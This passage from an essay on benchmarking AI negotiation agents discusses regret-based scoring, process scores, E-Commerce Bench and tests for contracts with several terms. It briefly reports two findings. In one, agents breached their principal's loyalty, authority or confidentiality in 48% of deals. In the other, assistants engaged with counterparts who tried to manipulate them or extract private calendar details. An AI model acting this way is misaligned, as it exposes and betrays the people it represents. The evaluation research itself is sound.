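In a single negotiation, a delegate can also beat the oracle by luck, because the oracle is best only on average and the counterpart's program decides partly at random whether to accept an offer. If the program happens to accept a greedy price, the delegate may do better than the oracle without having bargained well. Such luck matters less over 1,800 negotiations than it does for a principal with one contract.

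### Judging how the delegate bargained

A delegate can get a good price without being careful, since the other side may open with a generous offer. Microsoft therefore adds a process score called due diligence. A fixed program works out what a reasonable agent would do at each step, such as gathering information first, opening with a favourable position and conceding only after trying better options. The score is the share of the agent's choices that match the program's.

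Microsoft then divides each score at 0.5 to get four labels:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of 0.5 or more | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of the haggling tasks. The other three models were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they usually bargained as the program recommended but still got poor prices. In the calendar tasks, Gemini 3 Flash was robust 90% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was robust 63% of the time.

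The choice of *A* can change these labels. A diligent delegate that pays $84 for the camera scores 0.40, which is ineffective, if we compare its deal with the seller's limit, but 0.57, which is robust, if we compare it with the best reachable price of $72. The haggling results are probably too low for the choice of *A* to raise them to 0.5. An outcome of 0.05 would rise to 0.5 only if the best reachable outcome were 0.10, meaning nobody could have captured more than a tenth of the zone. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out because Microsoft does not report the best result anyone could have reached against Gemini 3 Flash.

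The process score needs no list of alternatives, so it is useful when the other side's limit is unknown. But it counts every matching choice equally, which is a different weakness. A delegate might gather information, open low, hold firm through several offers, then accept $95 when one more message would have brought $84. If that is its only mismatch in ten decisions, it still scores 0.9, though the mistake costs its principal $11. A delegate with an unusual but effective strategy could get a low score and an excellent price.

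Some faults do not show up in the price. Liu found that 48% of the agreements reached by the 17 models involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In 29% of those agreements, the principal still did better than their limit, so a grader who looked only at the terms would have seen a gain.

Whether a delegate should have made any deal can also depend on how the other side behaves. In some of Microsoft's negotiations, the requestor tried to manipulate the assistant or extract private details from the calendar. Most models rarely refused these requests, and their outcomes became substantially worse when they engaged. "No agreement" is a serious alternative in these cases, but part of its value is the privacy that refusing protects, which a score for meeting times doesn't count.

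### When nobody knows the other side's limit

All these tests rely on information that people grading real deals rarely have. In a test, the evaluator knows the seller's limit because the evaluator set it. After a real sale, the seller may refuse to reveal the limit or may lie about it, so the $60 in our example would be a guess.

A grader can still report a range. The seller's offers were definitely available at some point, so they give a minimum regret, which is $0 for the camera. If market prices suggest that the seller's limit was between $50 and $70, the regret measured against the prices both sides would accept is between $14 and $34, so the principal lost at most $34. The range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than giving a single figure that depends on a guess.

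Replaying the negotiation with other agents can narrow the range if a realistic counterparty is available. Real sellers usually won't negotiate over the same camera 50 times, so a language model can play the seller, but the reachable price then depends on which model the grader picks. If the model concedes more easily than the real seller did, the reference price will be too low and the delegate will look worse than it was.

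*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has agents run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. They buy stock from 576 suppliers based on data from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. The suppliers set prices and make concessions by fixed rules that the researchers adapted from Zhang and colleagues' counterpart. An evaluator who knows a supplier's cost floor could treat it as the best price, but agents don't know the suppliers' costs, so this would again hold them responsible for a hidden limit.

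Repeat purchases allow a comparison without the floor. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent pushed the price down over the year. Earlier prices are evidence of what a supplier will accept, so *A* can reasonably include them if conditions have not changed. But an agent that gets an excellent price the first time has little room to improve, so it can look the same as one that never learns to bargain.

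The best available deal also depends on the other suppliers. In this simulation, sending a message takes 30 minutes of the agent's working day whether it goes to one supplier or ten, so asking several suppliers for quotes takes no extra time. A delegate that gets a good price from an expensive supplier may still have lost money for its principal, and a grader who considers only the chosen supplier's limit will miss this.

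Some low quotes do not belong in *A*, however, because about a quarter of the suppliers in the simulation turn fraudulent. If a supplier quotes $50 but would never deliver what it promised, a delegate that pays an honest supplier $84 has not lost $34. To include the $50 quote fairly, the grader would have to value it as the principal would if they knew about the fraud.

Year-end wealth cannot replace a grade for individual deals, because the final balance also depends on how an agent chooses products, sets retail prices and manages stock. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 led in both bargaining and fraud avoidance but finished in the middle for profit.

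### What a test with several terms would need

In all four benchmarks, a single known value function defines the agent's goal. Microsoft gives its calendar assistant a number for every time slot, and the price tests measure value in money. Liu's principal may tighten the limit during a negotiation, but this only replaces one known limit with another. The consistent set *U* therefore contains only one utility function, so maximum regret is the same as ordinary loss.

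This is a reasonable simplification when price is the only term. Every buyer prefers to pay less, so vagueness about trade-offs doesn't matter, and the choice of *A* determines the score. The buyer can still be vague only about the limit. If the camera's buyer had said only that it was "somewhere between $80 and $100", paying $84 might have been $4 worse than no agreement. The maximum regret against the seller's offers and "no agreement" would be $4 instead of 0. It would still be $24 against the prices both sides would accept.

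When a deal has several terms, both sets matter. For example, the delegate signed deal P, which scores 80 on price and 30 on delivery, and the principal's weight on price, *w*, is between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the supplier first offered a deal scoring (60, 30) and then P, and the delegate never asked about faster delivery. A competent negotiator could also have reached Q, which scores 52 on both terms. The supplier would also have signed R, which scores (30, 80), and S, which scores (100, 20).

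| Deals in *A* | Regret of P if *w* is 0.3 | Regret of P if *w* is 0.7 | Maximum regret of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's offers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The offers and Q, which a competent negotiator could have reached | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| All the deals that both sides would accept | 20 | 11 | 20 |

A tester who tells the delegate that *w* is 0.7 and compares P with the reachable deals will find nothing wrong. But a delegate that didn't know *w* had a good reason to ask about delivery, and its principal may have lost 7. Current price tests cannot reward that kind of question. Liu's agents can consult their principal only to get approval for an offer or a document, so they can't ask how much the principal would pay for faster delivery.

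To test delegates under these conditions, researchers could give them ordinary statements from a simulated principal, like those in the earlier experiments, and decide beforehand which constraints the statements place on *U*. The delegates should be able to ask further questions, but at a penalty. Liu's test has a simple version of this penalty, since asking for approval uses up one of the agent's ten turns. The researchers would also have to record when the principal answered each question, to judge the delegate by what it knew when it signed.

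The counterparty also needs preferences over several terms, and these should not just be the opposite of the principal's. In Microsoft's calendar task, the requestor's values are the inverse of the user's, so any change that helps one person hurts the other. Many real contracts leave room for both sides to gain. For instance, a supplier with idle lorries may deliver sooner at little cost in return for a slightly higher price that the principal is glad to pay. A test without such opportunities can't show whether a delegate finds them.

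If the counterparty followed fixed rules, like those Liu and Zhang and colleagues use, the researchers could search for every package it would sign. Finding the reachable packages is harder. For the camera, one number was enough, because the lowest reachable price is best for any buyer. With several terms, a reference negotiator that aims for a low price may never discover how fast the supplier can deliver. The researchers would have to run it separately for each corner of *U*, once with *w* set to 0.3 and once with it set to 0.7, and collect the packages it reaches. The reference negotiator should know no more about the supplier than the delegate did.

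Telling the reference negotiator the value of *w* does not unfairly disadvantage the delegate, which has to guess it, because the purpose of these runs is to find out what the supplier would have agreed to. Once the packages are in *A*, the grader can calculate the minimax regret and penalize the delegate only for regret above that level.

The work grows with the number of corners. For a long contract with millions of them, researchers would have to choose a few important ones, such as those a witness search finds, and could then miss some reachable packages. The true regret could therefore be higher than the measured regret, so the test report should list the corners the reference negotiator tried.
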